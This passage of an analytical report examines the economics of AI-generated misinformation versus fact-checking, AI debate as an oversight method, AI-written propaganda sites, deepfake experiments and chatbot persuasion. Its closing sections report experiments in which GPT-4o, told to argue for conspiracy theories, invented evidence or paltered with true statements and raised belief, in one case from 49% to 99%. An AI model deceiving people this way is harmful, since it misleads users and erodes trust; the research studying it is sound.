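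Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost. Huang and colleagues priced each search at 2.5 cents, one commercial provider's rate, which implies between four and five searches per article. The remaining 6.40 cents paid for the model to read the results and reason about them. Checking would still cost 4.4 times as much as writing if searches were free, and the searches alone cost 7.9 times as much as writing. Cheaper models will therefore not close the gap on their own, though a company that runs its own search engine would pay less than the listed rate.

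These prices are approximate, even though they are given to two decimal places. Huang and colleagues took the writing costs from the models' actual usage, but estimated the checking costs from the number of searches and the length of the agent's transcripts. They also left out attempts where a model refused or returned an unusable file. If half the attempts failed after using as much text as a successful one, a usable article would cost 2.90 cents and the average ratio would fall to about 6.

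*The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 21 specialists, one of whom wrote that the marginal cost of text is heading towards zero. At about a cent and a half per article, it is already close. Someone producing 1,000 false articles a day would save at most $14.50 a day if writing them became free.

### One check for many copies

The ratio of 12.4 compares one article with one check, but a checker who has refuted a claim once can use the result again. Suppose someone writes N articles that repeat K different false claims. Writing each article costs g, checking each claim costs c, and recognising that an article repeats a claim already checked costs m. The writer spends N × g and the checker spends K × c + N × m. The two sides spend the same when

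N/K = c / (g − m)

With the average prices from VEX-Bench and a matching cost of 0.1 cents, writing and checking cost the same at 17.86 / (1.45 − 0.1), or about 13, articles per claim. Writing 1,000 articles costs $14.50. Checking them costs $1.18 if they all repeat one false claim about the flood, but almost $180 if each makes a different false claim.

The matching cost matters most when the writer uses a cheap model. At Grok's price of 0.13 cents per article, a claim must appear in more than 700 articles before the checker breaks even. If matching costs 0.2 cents per article, the checker spends more than the writer however often the claim recurs. Generative models can also make matching harder by rewording the same claim thousands of times. Software that looks for identical text will miss the new versions, so the checker needs a method that compares meaning.

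Many articles need no check, because most of what people publish reaches hardly anyone. A checker can wait until an item starts to spread and ignore the rest, although some readers will then see a false item before the check is finished. At the average prices, a checker who examines fewer than 8% of the articles spends less than the writer, even without reusing any result. Huang and colleagues also argue that a model can make an article look urgent, with specific claims, serious consequences and the names of real agencies, so that it gets checked sooner.

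The checker also doesn't know in advance which articles are false. If one in 50 of the articles that attract attention is false, the checker pays for 50 checks on average to find it, which comes to $8.93 rather than the 18 cents for a single check.

### The price of a human check

Eighteen cents, the price of one check in VEX-Bench, would pay a fact-checker who earns $30 an hour for about 21 seconds of work. Fact-checking organisations rarely publish what a single check costs them, but their income gives a rough idea. According to Nieman Lab, the British charity Full Fact made $171,800 from fact-checking in six months of 2019. At the VEX-Bench price, that sum would pay for about 960,000 checks, or more than 5,000 a day. Even if Full Fact had completed ten checks every day, which would be a lot for a small newsroom, it would still have earned about $95 per check.

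If a check costs $95, the break-even point rises from 13 articles per claim to about 7,000. But the two kinds of check are not interchangeable, because a human fact-checker can call a hospital or ask a ministry for a document, while the agent in VEX-Bench could only read public web pages.

Human checking capacity is also shrinking. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, more than 30 stopped publishing and 10 started. In Poynter's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), 141 organisations reported their 2025 budgets, and the median was between $100,001 and $500,000. About 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. A budget of $300,000 would pay for 1.7 million of the agent's checks, so an organisation that could safely hand routine look-ups to a machine would have much more time for telephone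 calls.

### What an AI checker can settle

Whether AI could check content safely depends on how often it is right, and there is less evidence about its accuracy than about its price. Farooq and de Vreese found 314 works on generative AI and misinformation published up to 2024. Only about 4% dealt mainly with using AI against misinformation, and these had tested some interventions but not shown that they would work on a large scale.

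In VEX-Bench, the agent found support for about 96% of the claims in the genuine articles. When models had altered those articles, it found support for between 25% and 83% of the claims, depending on how the models had altered them. A misleading article made from a true one keeps most of the true statements, so the 83% figure does not necessarily mean that the agent was fooled. A checker has to find the few statements that have changed and judge how they affect the whole article.

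A support rate of 96% can also produce many false alarms. If a genuine article makes ten claims and the agent has an independent 96% chance of finding support for each, it will find support for all ten only 66% of the time. A platform that flagged every article with an unsupported claim would flag about a third of its genuine news. If 20 articles in 1,000 were false and the agent caught all of them, the platform would flag about 350 articles, of which about 330 would be genuine.

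Huang and colleagues report that models wrote articles citing real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, alongside invented experts, and that the agent could not settle some claims without specialist advice or unpublished data. The 17.86 cents therefore pays for an attempted check, which does not always produce a verdict. Such an agent is especially likely to fail when checking a fabricated report from the first hours of a disaster.

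An agent that relies on the web can also pick up falsehoods from it. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers in important American congressional races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in its *Reports* that leading chatbots repeated false claims favourable to China in 33% of tests in Mandarin and 24% in English. These tests used leading questions and other prompts, so they do not give the error rate of an agent instructed to check a claim.

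Brandolini also spoke of refuting a claim, which takes more than checking it because somebody has to tell the people who believed it. Farooq and de Vreese describe an experiment by Tang, Burston and colleagues in which American parents saw corrections of vaccine misinformation on Reddit. The first time the parents saw the misinformation, a correction from a bot reduced false beliefs, while one from an ordinary user did not. When they saw the misinformation again, the bot's correction no longer worked. A bot can repeat a correction at almost no cost, but repetition alone may not keep changing minds.

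### Why refuting a lie might be the easier task

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge who could not answer it alone. The proposal depends on the conjecture that the imbalance is reversed in such a debate, so that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep every part of a story consistent under questioning, while the opponent needs to expose only one false part.

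For example, suppose a death toll is the sum of 1,024 local lists, and one debater has inflated it. The opponent asks for the subtotals of the two halves. These must add up to the false total, so at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one, asks for the subtotals of its two halves, and keeps going until a single list is left, which takes ten rounds. The judge can then find that the total rests on a false figure by counting the names on that one list.

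The procedure saves effort for the judge but not for the opponent, who must already know which subtotals are wrong. Someone still has to pay F, the cost of finding that out. Brandolini's law and the debate thesis are therefore compatible, since the law concerns the effort of preparing a refutation and the thesis concerns the effort an onlooker needs to follow one. The prices in VEX-Bench cover only the preparation.

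In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether debates between language models help judges answer questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so the judges had an easy and trusted way to check evidence.

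In 1994 the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term "Gish gallop", after the creationist Duane Gish, for the tactic of making so many weak points in a debate that an opponent has no time to answer them. A formal debate can prevent this by requiring speakers to finish defending one point before they raise another. Public arguments seldom have such rules. On social media, nobody can make a liar answer, and the audience can leave at any time.

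*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a weakness in even a well-run debate. Suppose a 200-step argument reaches a false conclusion because one step is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but cannot show the judge where the argument fails. A step chosen at random has a 1 in 200 chance of being the wrong one, so each step the judge examines will probably look sound. The judge cannot simply reject all long arguments, because many true conclusions also depend on them.

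Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offer a partial remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other assigns each a probability instead of having to locate the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can win without needing far more computation than a dishonest one, provided that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Many factual disputes, including the one about the death toll, should meet this condition, but long chains of inference, such as those about the effects of a tax, may not.

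### A propaganda site before and after AI

The prices so far come from benchmarks and worked examples, but real propaganda has other expenses. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes the Russian operation during the 2016 American election, in which a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, or two or three per person. The text of 1,000 articles would now cost $14.50 at the average price in VEX-Bench. But the team also ran invented personalities and 470 pages, accounts and groups, so the cost of writing does not show how many of the 400 people a model could replace.

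A better test is a propaganda outlet that adopted AI partway through its operation. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. From an almost complete record of its posts, they analysed 22,889 articles published from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word from a few outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, it reworded the stories but kept their facts, quotations and pictures. Some also contained stray notes from the language model, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author.

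The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They could not see the operation's budget or rule out other changes inside it, such as new staff.

The increase is smaller than one would expect if AI had made production almost effortless. One explanation is that the site's earlier method, copying articles, already took little effort. The model let the operators choose the tone. Notes it left behind show that they had asked for articles cynical about NATO and the US government, or favourable to Republicans. They could therefore use material from mainstream outlets, which lacked the slant they wanted, and translated material from Russian state media. The range of topics also grew, from 0.29 to 0.45 on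 a statistical measure of how many subjects each article touched.

To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after it, to 880 American adults. Reading an article from either period substantially increased agreement with its main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The researchers therefore found no evidence that the propaganda became weaker as its volume grew, though with only 20 articles on one subject, the experiment could have missed a small change in persuasiveness.

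Most of those articles were rewritten news reports. There were thousands of them, and they probably served to make DC Weekly look like a real newspaper. Checking them one by one would have wasted money, because many of their facts were accurate. The operation's main lies were more than a dozen wholly invented stories that the site helped to spread, including one that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. A single investigation, by the BBC and researchers at Clemson University, exposed the whole site in December 2023, but the operators soon launched similar sites under other names.

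### Counting AI-written news sites

Sites that publish AI-written news have since become common, though counts vary. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, listed 3,006 of them in 16 languages as of 17 March 2026. A site is listed if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-written content without significant human oversight, looks like an ordinary news site and does not disclose its use of AI. Software flags candidates, and human analysts remove those flagged by mistake. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that the list more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

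*Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), by the publishers' association GESTE, the audience-research company Médiamétrie and the news site Next, puts the number of AI-generated news sites in French alone at nearly 15,000, five times the count above. The French count comes from Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at Next, who told The Media Online that he had found about 75 such sites by May 2024, more than 500 by that December and 1,000 by February 2025. Some of this growth is real and some reflects a longer search with more helpers, but the figures do not show how much is due to each.

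Neither list measures how much of the content is false. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the French sites Manach first came across had translated articles from outlets such as Politico and Euronews or paraphrased the work of real journalists. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, so the number of sites is a poor guide to the number of people behind them, and a search engine that identified one operator could remove many sites at once.

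Some operators pay for sites that readers already know. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, a company that bought established news sites and filled them with AI-written articles under the names of invented writers. The company says its sites receive 50 million page views a month. If text is almost free but operators still pay for a known name, then attention is scarcer than text.

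Sites that paraphrase accurate reporting may still reduce how much of it gets produced. They pay to write the text but leave the cost of finding the facts to the newspapers they copy, and they compete with those newspapers for readers and advertising. According to The Media Online, one French site plagiarised about 6,000 articles a day, and more than 40 French media outlets took legal action against it.

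## Whether synthetic text, images and video change beliefs

False content, however cheap to produce, affects public belief only if it changes what people think. To find out whether it does, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an item, such as a journalist's news story and a language model's version of it, and then ask everyone the same questions. People in these experiments only read or watch, whereas a chatbot can also persuade people by responding to their arguments.

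### Believing a picture and changing one's mind

Researchers could use the fake "after" image of Trishuli Bazaar to measure at least four outcomes. They could ask viewers whether the picture is real (belief in the item), how well the government had prepared for the flood (attitude), whether they remember seeing the town under water on the news (memory), or whether they would post the picture (intention to share).

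People can find a fake credible without changing their views, and the reverse also happens. Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice* describes how its writer saw a fake photograph of President Trump using a walker, took it for real and kept scrolling. Credible reports about Trump's bruised hands and swollen ankles had already made the writer doubt his health, so the picture was easy to believe and barely changed the writer's view. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 studies by Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment by Hameleers and colleagues in which a deepfake lowered people's opinion of a politician even though they did not find the clip credible.

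Video seems to affect what people believe happened more than it affects their opinions. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* cites a 2021 study by Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that people are more likely to believe an event happened when they see it on video than when they read about it, but that video is barely more persuasive than text.

### What the other group saw

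To find out what deepfake technology adds to a lie, researchers have to compare the deepfake with the same lie in writing. Suppose people rate a politician at 50 out of 100 if they have seen nothing, 44 after reading about an invented scandal, and 43 after watching a deepfake of it. The deepfake lowers the rating by seven points, but six of them come from the accusation and only one from the video. An experiment that compared the deepfake only with no message would find the seven-point drop but couldn't separate the two effects. For text, researchers have to compare the model's version with a person's.

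Testing whether generative models favour falsehood takes four kinds of item: true and false ones by people, and true and false ones by a model. Models favour falsehood, in this sense, if they raise belief in false items more than in true ones, or

(false by AI − false by people) − (true by AI − true by people) > 0

where each term is the average belief in that kind of item. A model that writes more convincingly than people do will raise belief in its false items, but if it raises belief in its true items just as much, readers are no worse at telling the two apart.

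### True and false items from the same model

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, compared true and false tweets written by people and by GPT-3, a model released in 2020. They collected real tweets on eleven topics, including vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth, had GPT-3 write others, and asked 697 people which were accurate. Readers accepted 8% of the false tweets by people and 11% of those by GPT-3, a difference of 3 percentage points. For true tweets, the difference was 12 points, with readers accepting 72% of those by people and 84% of those by GPT-3.

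GPT-3 may have written more clearly than people did. Readers took 21 seconds on average to judge a true tweet by GPT-3 and 29 seconds to judge one by a person. They could not tell which tweets a machine had written, and thought most of GPT-3's were by people. The choice of topics limits the result, though. Most participants had a university degree and probably already knew what scientists say about homeopathy for cancer, and a better-written tweet is unlikely to change what they believe about it.

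*Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which used a newer model and less settled claims. In May and June 2025, Stefkovics and Gere surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries about news of the war in Ukraine. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the headlines of true and false stories and had it write a short item and create a picture for each. Each participant rated two true and two false items made by people, and two true and two false items made by GPT-4o, on a four-point scale. Participants did not know that a model had made some of the items.

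Participants rated 57% of the true items and 34% of the false ones as mostly or completely real. They gave the same ratings to 44% of the items produced by people and 47% of those produced by GPT-4o, a much smaller difference. The table shows both experiments, with the European results in standard deviations above or below the rating of a true item produced by a person.

| Item | Spitale and colleagues: share accepted as true | Stefkovics and Gere: rating |
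|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 72% | 0 |
| True, by AI | 84% | +0.08 |
| False, by a person | 8% | −0.50 |
| False, by AI | 11% | −0.43 |
| AI's gain for false items minus its gain for true ones | −9 points | −0.01 |

GPT-3 therefore helped true items more than false ones, and GPT-4o helped both about equally. People with more education, or with a stronger habit of checking their first intuition, were better at telling true items from false ones, but whether a person or the model had made the item mattered little in any group.

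More than 27,000 people took part in the European study, but they judged only 24 different items, and Stefkovics and Gere acknowledge that other headlines might have given a different result. The researchers also chose the headlines that GPT-4o started from, so the experiment tested GPT-4o's wording and pictures but not its ability to invent a lie that people want to believe.

Earlier results with false items alone are mixed. In an American experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues, reported in The Decoder's *Users can't tell the difference between AI-generated and human fake news*, readers judged AI-written fake news slightly less accurate than fake news written by people. About 12% were willing to share either kind.

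Knowing the place a story describes may not protect readers from fake news about it. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) found that South Africans were better than other participants at recognising true news about their country, but worse at spotting AI-written fakes about it. They judged the stories by content, using what they knew of the country, while the others relied more on style and structure. A model can easily produce a story that fits what locals know. But a greater tendency to believe news about South Africa could also explain these results, even if South Africans were no worse at telling true from false.

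### Propaganda in article form

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured whether readers came to agree with an article, not whether they thought it was real. They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably linked to the Iranian or Russian state. For each one, they had GPT-3 write three articles making the same main point. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US-Mexico border. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read articles on two of the topics and said how far they agreed with the main claims. They also rated their agreement with the claims on the other four topics, without reading anything about them.

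Without an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended claim. When Goldstein and colleagues removed them, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly different from the result for the original propaganda.

Human help improved the output. When a fluent English speaker corrected the instructions and examples given to GPT-3, agreement reached 46.4%. Agreement with the best of the three resulting articles on each topic was 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. Some of that lead is luck, because Goldstein and colleagues used the readers' answers to identify the best articles. If each article had about 400 readers, the best of three equally persuasive articles would appear about two points better than their average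 by chance. A propagandist who had to choose before publication would also sometimes pick a less persuasive article.

The effects are large partly because few Americans had firm opinions on these subjects and participants answered straight after reading. In PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*, messages about public policy moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average, whether they were attributed to an AI, attributed to a human expert or unlabelled. Neither experiment compared false articles with true ones, so neither shows whether false ones persuade better. Goldstein and colleagues describe several of their six claims as false or debatable, and a reader who came to accept one of the others may not have been misled.

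*Generative Propaganda* used largely the same measure of agreement for articles from DC Weekly. After the site adopted AI, its articles remained about as persuasive, and readers were no less willing to share them. Both experiments suggest that using a model saves propagandists work but does not make each article noticeably more persuasive. GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models could well do better, but GPT-4o's small gain in the European study suggests that credibility, at least for short news items, had not risen much by 2025.

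### The same lie on video

People often expect deepfakes to be more dangerous than written lies because viewers see and hear the event for themselves. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* by comparing deepfakes with the same falsehood in other formats. They made the deepfakes with a professional actor and technical partners.

*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment with 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed that contained real stories about the Democratic presidential candidates. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about one of them, Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary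 attack advertisement or nothing extra. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%.

The deepfake also lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or even the attack advertisement, a format that campaigns have used for decades. If the experiment had compared the deepfake only with a clean feed, the drop could have been presented as proof of the deepfake's power.

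Only six of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed compared deepfakes with text or with text and photographs. Two found that deepfakes were no more credible than text, two found that they created no more false memories, and two found that people rated them as more credible and vivid. In one of the last two, by Hwang and colleagues, one group saw only a text and the other saw the text with the deepfake, so the second group had more material. The findings of no difference have a weakness too, because a test with a clumsy fake reveals little about what a good one could do. Only four of the 20 experiments in the review reported checking the quality of their deepfakes by measuring how credible they were.

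Video may fail to outperform text because the forger has to get the voice, face and manner of speaking right as well as the words, which gives a suspicious viewer more clues. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes*, 2,215 participants told real political speeches from fabricated ones more accurately when they could see and hear the speaker than when they had only a transcript.

People can also recognise a fake clip by its content. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same people to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21% identified the short fake clip in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% identified the one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. A forger who wants to be believed therefore has reason to show people something they already half expect, but such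 a clip, like the picture of Trump's walker, gives them little reason to change their minds. A false claim that was both surprising and believable would do more damage.

The maker of a synthetic video can also choose who delivers the message, a possible advantage that these comparisons leave out. Farooq and de Vreese describe an experiment by Wack and Parry on the movement for an independent Cape in South Africa, which draws its support mainly from white residents. Deepfake speakers who were not white slightly increased support for the movement, and the effect was larger when Black participants saw a Black speaker. A campaign could hire actors instead, but a generator lets it produce a different speaker for every audience at little extra cost.

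### What happens as the flaws disappear

Viewers of 2020 deepfakes could sometimes see that the edge of the face was blurred or that the lips did not match the words. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, measured the effect of such flaws. They recorded an actor giving a seven-minute lesson about viruses, then replaced the face, the voice or both with synthetic ones. In September 2023 they showed the versions to American adults and analysed answers from 365 of them.

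The original recording scored 6.18 on a seven-point credibility scale, and the version with both a synthetic face and a synthetic voice scored 5.64. Replacing only the face or only the voice did not lower credibility significantly. Participants found the fully synthetic lesson somewhat less credible but learned as much from it as from the recording. The lesson was accurate, and the experiment did not test whether people would absorb a false one as readily.

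Better generators could raise the average rating of a synthetic lesson by roughly 0.54 points, to the recording's 6.18, if viewers could no longer tell the two apart. But removing the flaws would not make a fake more credible than a genuine recording of the same speaker saying the same words.

The comparison between video and text could change more. People recognise genuine speeches as genuine more readily on video than in a transcript. If fabricated speeches looked and sounded equally real, viewers would lose the clues that helped them spot fakes but would still tend to trust what they see. Barari and colleagues found in 2020 that fabricated video and text deceived people about equally often, but this may not hold for the generators of 2026. The effect on opinions is likely to be smaller. If Wittenberg and colleagues are right that video is barely more persuasive than text, then making fabricated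 video more realistic should add little to how persuasive a message is, even if more people believe that the event took place.

This reasoning assumes that viewers still trust video, but some already have doubts. Of the people who saw Wegmann and colleagues' untouched recording, 14% said that someone had digitally altered it and 39% did not know. Those who suspected an alteration tended to find the video less credible, although the data do not show which came first. Vaccari and Chadwick reported a similar effect in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. A deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Trump was no more likely to mislead viewers than a longer version that revealed that it was fake, but it left many more of them unsure whether the video was real.

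### Remembering what never happened

Psychologists were creating false memories with altered pictures long before generative models existed. In a study described by Ching and colleagues, Wade and colleagues showed people doctored photographs of a childhood ride in a hot-air balloon, and some then falsely remembered the ride. In a study by Sacchi and colleagues, doctored photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest changed what people recalled about it.

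Neither study included a group that received the same false information in words. When Garry and Wade made that comparison, photographs produced no more false memories than a written story did, possibly because readers have to imagine the scene and so process the false details more deeply. The first experiments with deepfakes gave similar results. In one, Murphy and colleagues showed people scenes from nonexistent film remakes, with famous actors' faces in the leading roles. Some participants remembered the films, but a short written description produced as many false memories.

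*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, a later study of 443 people, gives more reason for concern. It compared text and synthetic audio with political deepfake videos that a first-year student made quickly using tools anyone could find online. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6% of participants falsely remembered the event after reading about it and 14% after hearing or watching a deepfake. The figure was 25% for a better video that the student made with a paid service.

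The rise from 14% to 25% suggests that quality matters, but if the participants were split evenly across four formats, it is a difference between only about 16 people and 28. PsyPost cautions in its headline that homemade deepfakes may be no more effective than plain text. Their influence on political attitudes was modest overall and absent for one of the two stories. People questioned shortly after watching a clip may also mistake their memory of the clip for a memory of the event, especially if the clip is vivid. Asking them again some weeks later, when their memory of the clip has faded, would better test whether they believe the false event happened.

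### Delay and repetition

All 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed questioned participants only immediately, when any effect was probably near its peak. Immediate answers can't show how quickly an effect fades. The 19-point effect of GPT-3's propaganda would shrink to about one point after four weeks if it halved every week, but only to about 17 points if it halved every six months.

Answers collected right after people see a fake can also understate its effect. In what psychologists call the "sleeper effect", a message grows more persuasive over time because people remember what it said but forget why they rejected it. A viewer who dismisses a deepfake could remember its accusation a month later but forget that the video was fake. Ching and colleagues raise this possibility and note that experiments with deepfakes had yet to test it.

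PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment in which more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered questions at the start, two days later and three days after that. Americans saw either a genuine address or a manipulated video in which the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. The politicians' reputations suffered even when viewers realised that the video was fake. But the experiment compared the fake video with a genuine address, not with a written report of the same invented remarks, so the remarks may have caused the damage rather than the video.

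Repetition could matter more than any single item, because a generative model can restate one claim in many ways. People tend to judge a statement as truer after seeing it several times (the illusory truth effect). Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI strengthens this effect in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They took posts that real campaigns had copied word for word across many accounts. Some claimed that the 2020 American election had been stolen, others that a secret elite was using the Covid-19 pandemic for profit and power. ChatGPT rewrote the posts, making their vocabulary 44% more varied while keeping most of the meaning. The 1,200 participants read either the identical copies, the rewritten posts or unrelated ones.

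Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief in the false claims overall. The rewritten posts raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points on a six-point scale, but the margin of error included zero. Most participants already rejected the claims, and repetition works best on statements that people are unsure about. Belief rose 0.30 points more among Republicans, who were more inclined to believe the claims from the start, than among Democrats. Dash and colleagues had not planned to compare the parties, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

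The rewritten posts made participants think that more people agreed with the campaign's broad claim, with an estimated increase of 1.7 points. The estimated increase from the identical copies was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was well within the margin of error, so the results don't show that rewriting worked better.

Willingness to share the posts followed a different pattern. People who had repeatedly read the same wording became less willing to share them, perhaps because the copying made the campaign obvious. Those who had read rewritten versions were about as willing as people who had seen unrelated posts. Rewriting may therefore help a campaign more by removing signs of copying that would put readers off than by convincing them. The experiment measured what participants said they would share, which is not always what people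 share in a real feed.

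## Whether AI persuades better with truth or with falsehood

Language models change people's opinions more in conversation than through a written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with GPT-4o moved people's political opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model. With the later GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. Conversation would favour falsehood only if this advantage were larger for false claims than for true ones.

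### Two predictions

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side of a dispute, from asymmetric ones, which favour the side that is right. Violence is symmetric, and so is storytelling, because a tobacco company can make as moving a documentary as a health institute can. Alexander argues that logical debate is asymmetric because the side that is right can offer stronger evidence and cite more experts.

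Alexander applied this claim only to debates in which both people want to take part, respect each other, stick to the subject and accept that they might be wrong. A chatbot instructed to win does not meet the last condition, and it can produce evidence faster than anyone can check it.

The selection argument predicts the opposite result, because a speaker who is free to lie can use every true argument as well as invented ones. Which prediction holds depends largely on whether listeners notice invented evidence. When they do, a liar gains nothing by using it and may lose their trust. But an invented figure may work as well as a real one if listeners cannot check it during the conversation.

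### One conspiracy theory, two opposite instructions

Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with a language model could lower people's belief in conspiracy theories. The model argued only against the theories, so the result did not show whether it persuaded people because it was right or because it argued well.

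Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for and against conspiracy theories. In the first three of their four studies, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people with a rating between 25 and 75 could take part, which left room for belief to rise or fall and avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with a random half of the participants and against it with the rest. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory almost always meant arguing for a falsehood.

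In the first study, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and told it it could invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference well within the margin of error. The second study gave the same instructions to the standard GPT-4o. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, again not a significant difference. The safeguards hardly mattered, because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without them.

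One participant in the second study was 49% confident that the government sprayed chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied made-up evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

Very large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and a smaller number to abandon one almost completely. The scale may explain part of the gap, because the average starting belief was 55 out of 100 and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

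Participants did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. In the first study, they rated its arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after the misleading conversations. One likely reason is that the model agreed with something they already half believed.

Before participants left, the researchers told those who had heard arguments for a theory that the AI might have deceived them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant with the theory about aircraft ended at 10% belief. In the fourth study, people who had heard arguments against their theory received the same kind of correction and their belief stayed low, so the correction did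 not simply reverse the effect of the earlier conversation.

Few people outside an experiment get an immediate correction tailored to everything a chatbot has told them. Costello and colleagues corrected everyone they had misled, so their results cannot show how long a false belief would have lasted without a correction.

### What happened when the model had to tell the truth

In the third study, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%.

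Some of this drop in persuasion came from conversations in which the model did not do as instructed. In 14.8% of the conversations where it should have promoted the theory, it made no attempt to. Often it started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. For the overall average to be 4.6, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85.2%:

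0.852 × 7.8 + 0.148 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.5

If the model had promoted the theory equally well in every conversation, belief would therefore have risen by about 7.8 points, compared with 11.9 when it was allowed to lie. By this estimate, weaker arguments account for about four points of the decline and the model's failure to comply for about three. The split is rough because the model may have failed to comply on the theories that were hardest to defend honestly.

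Truth did have an advantage once the model had to be accurate. When Costello and colleagues left out the conversations in which the model would not promote a theory, arguing against a theory still moved belief 3.1 points further than arguing for one, though the margin of error only just excluded zero. The researchers had not registered the third study separately in advance, and its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. The age difference is unlikely to explain the whole result, because arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well in both groups.

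### Misleading people with true statements

GPT-4o made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories even when it didn't lie. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements.

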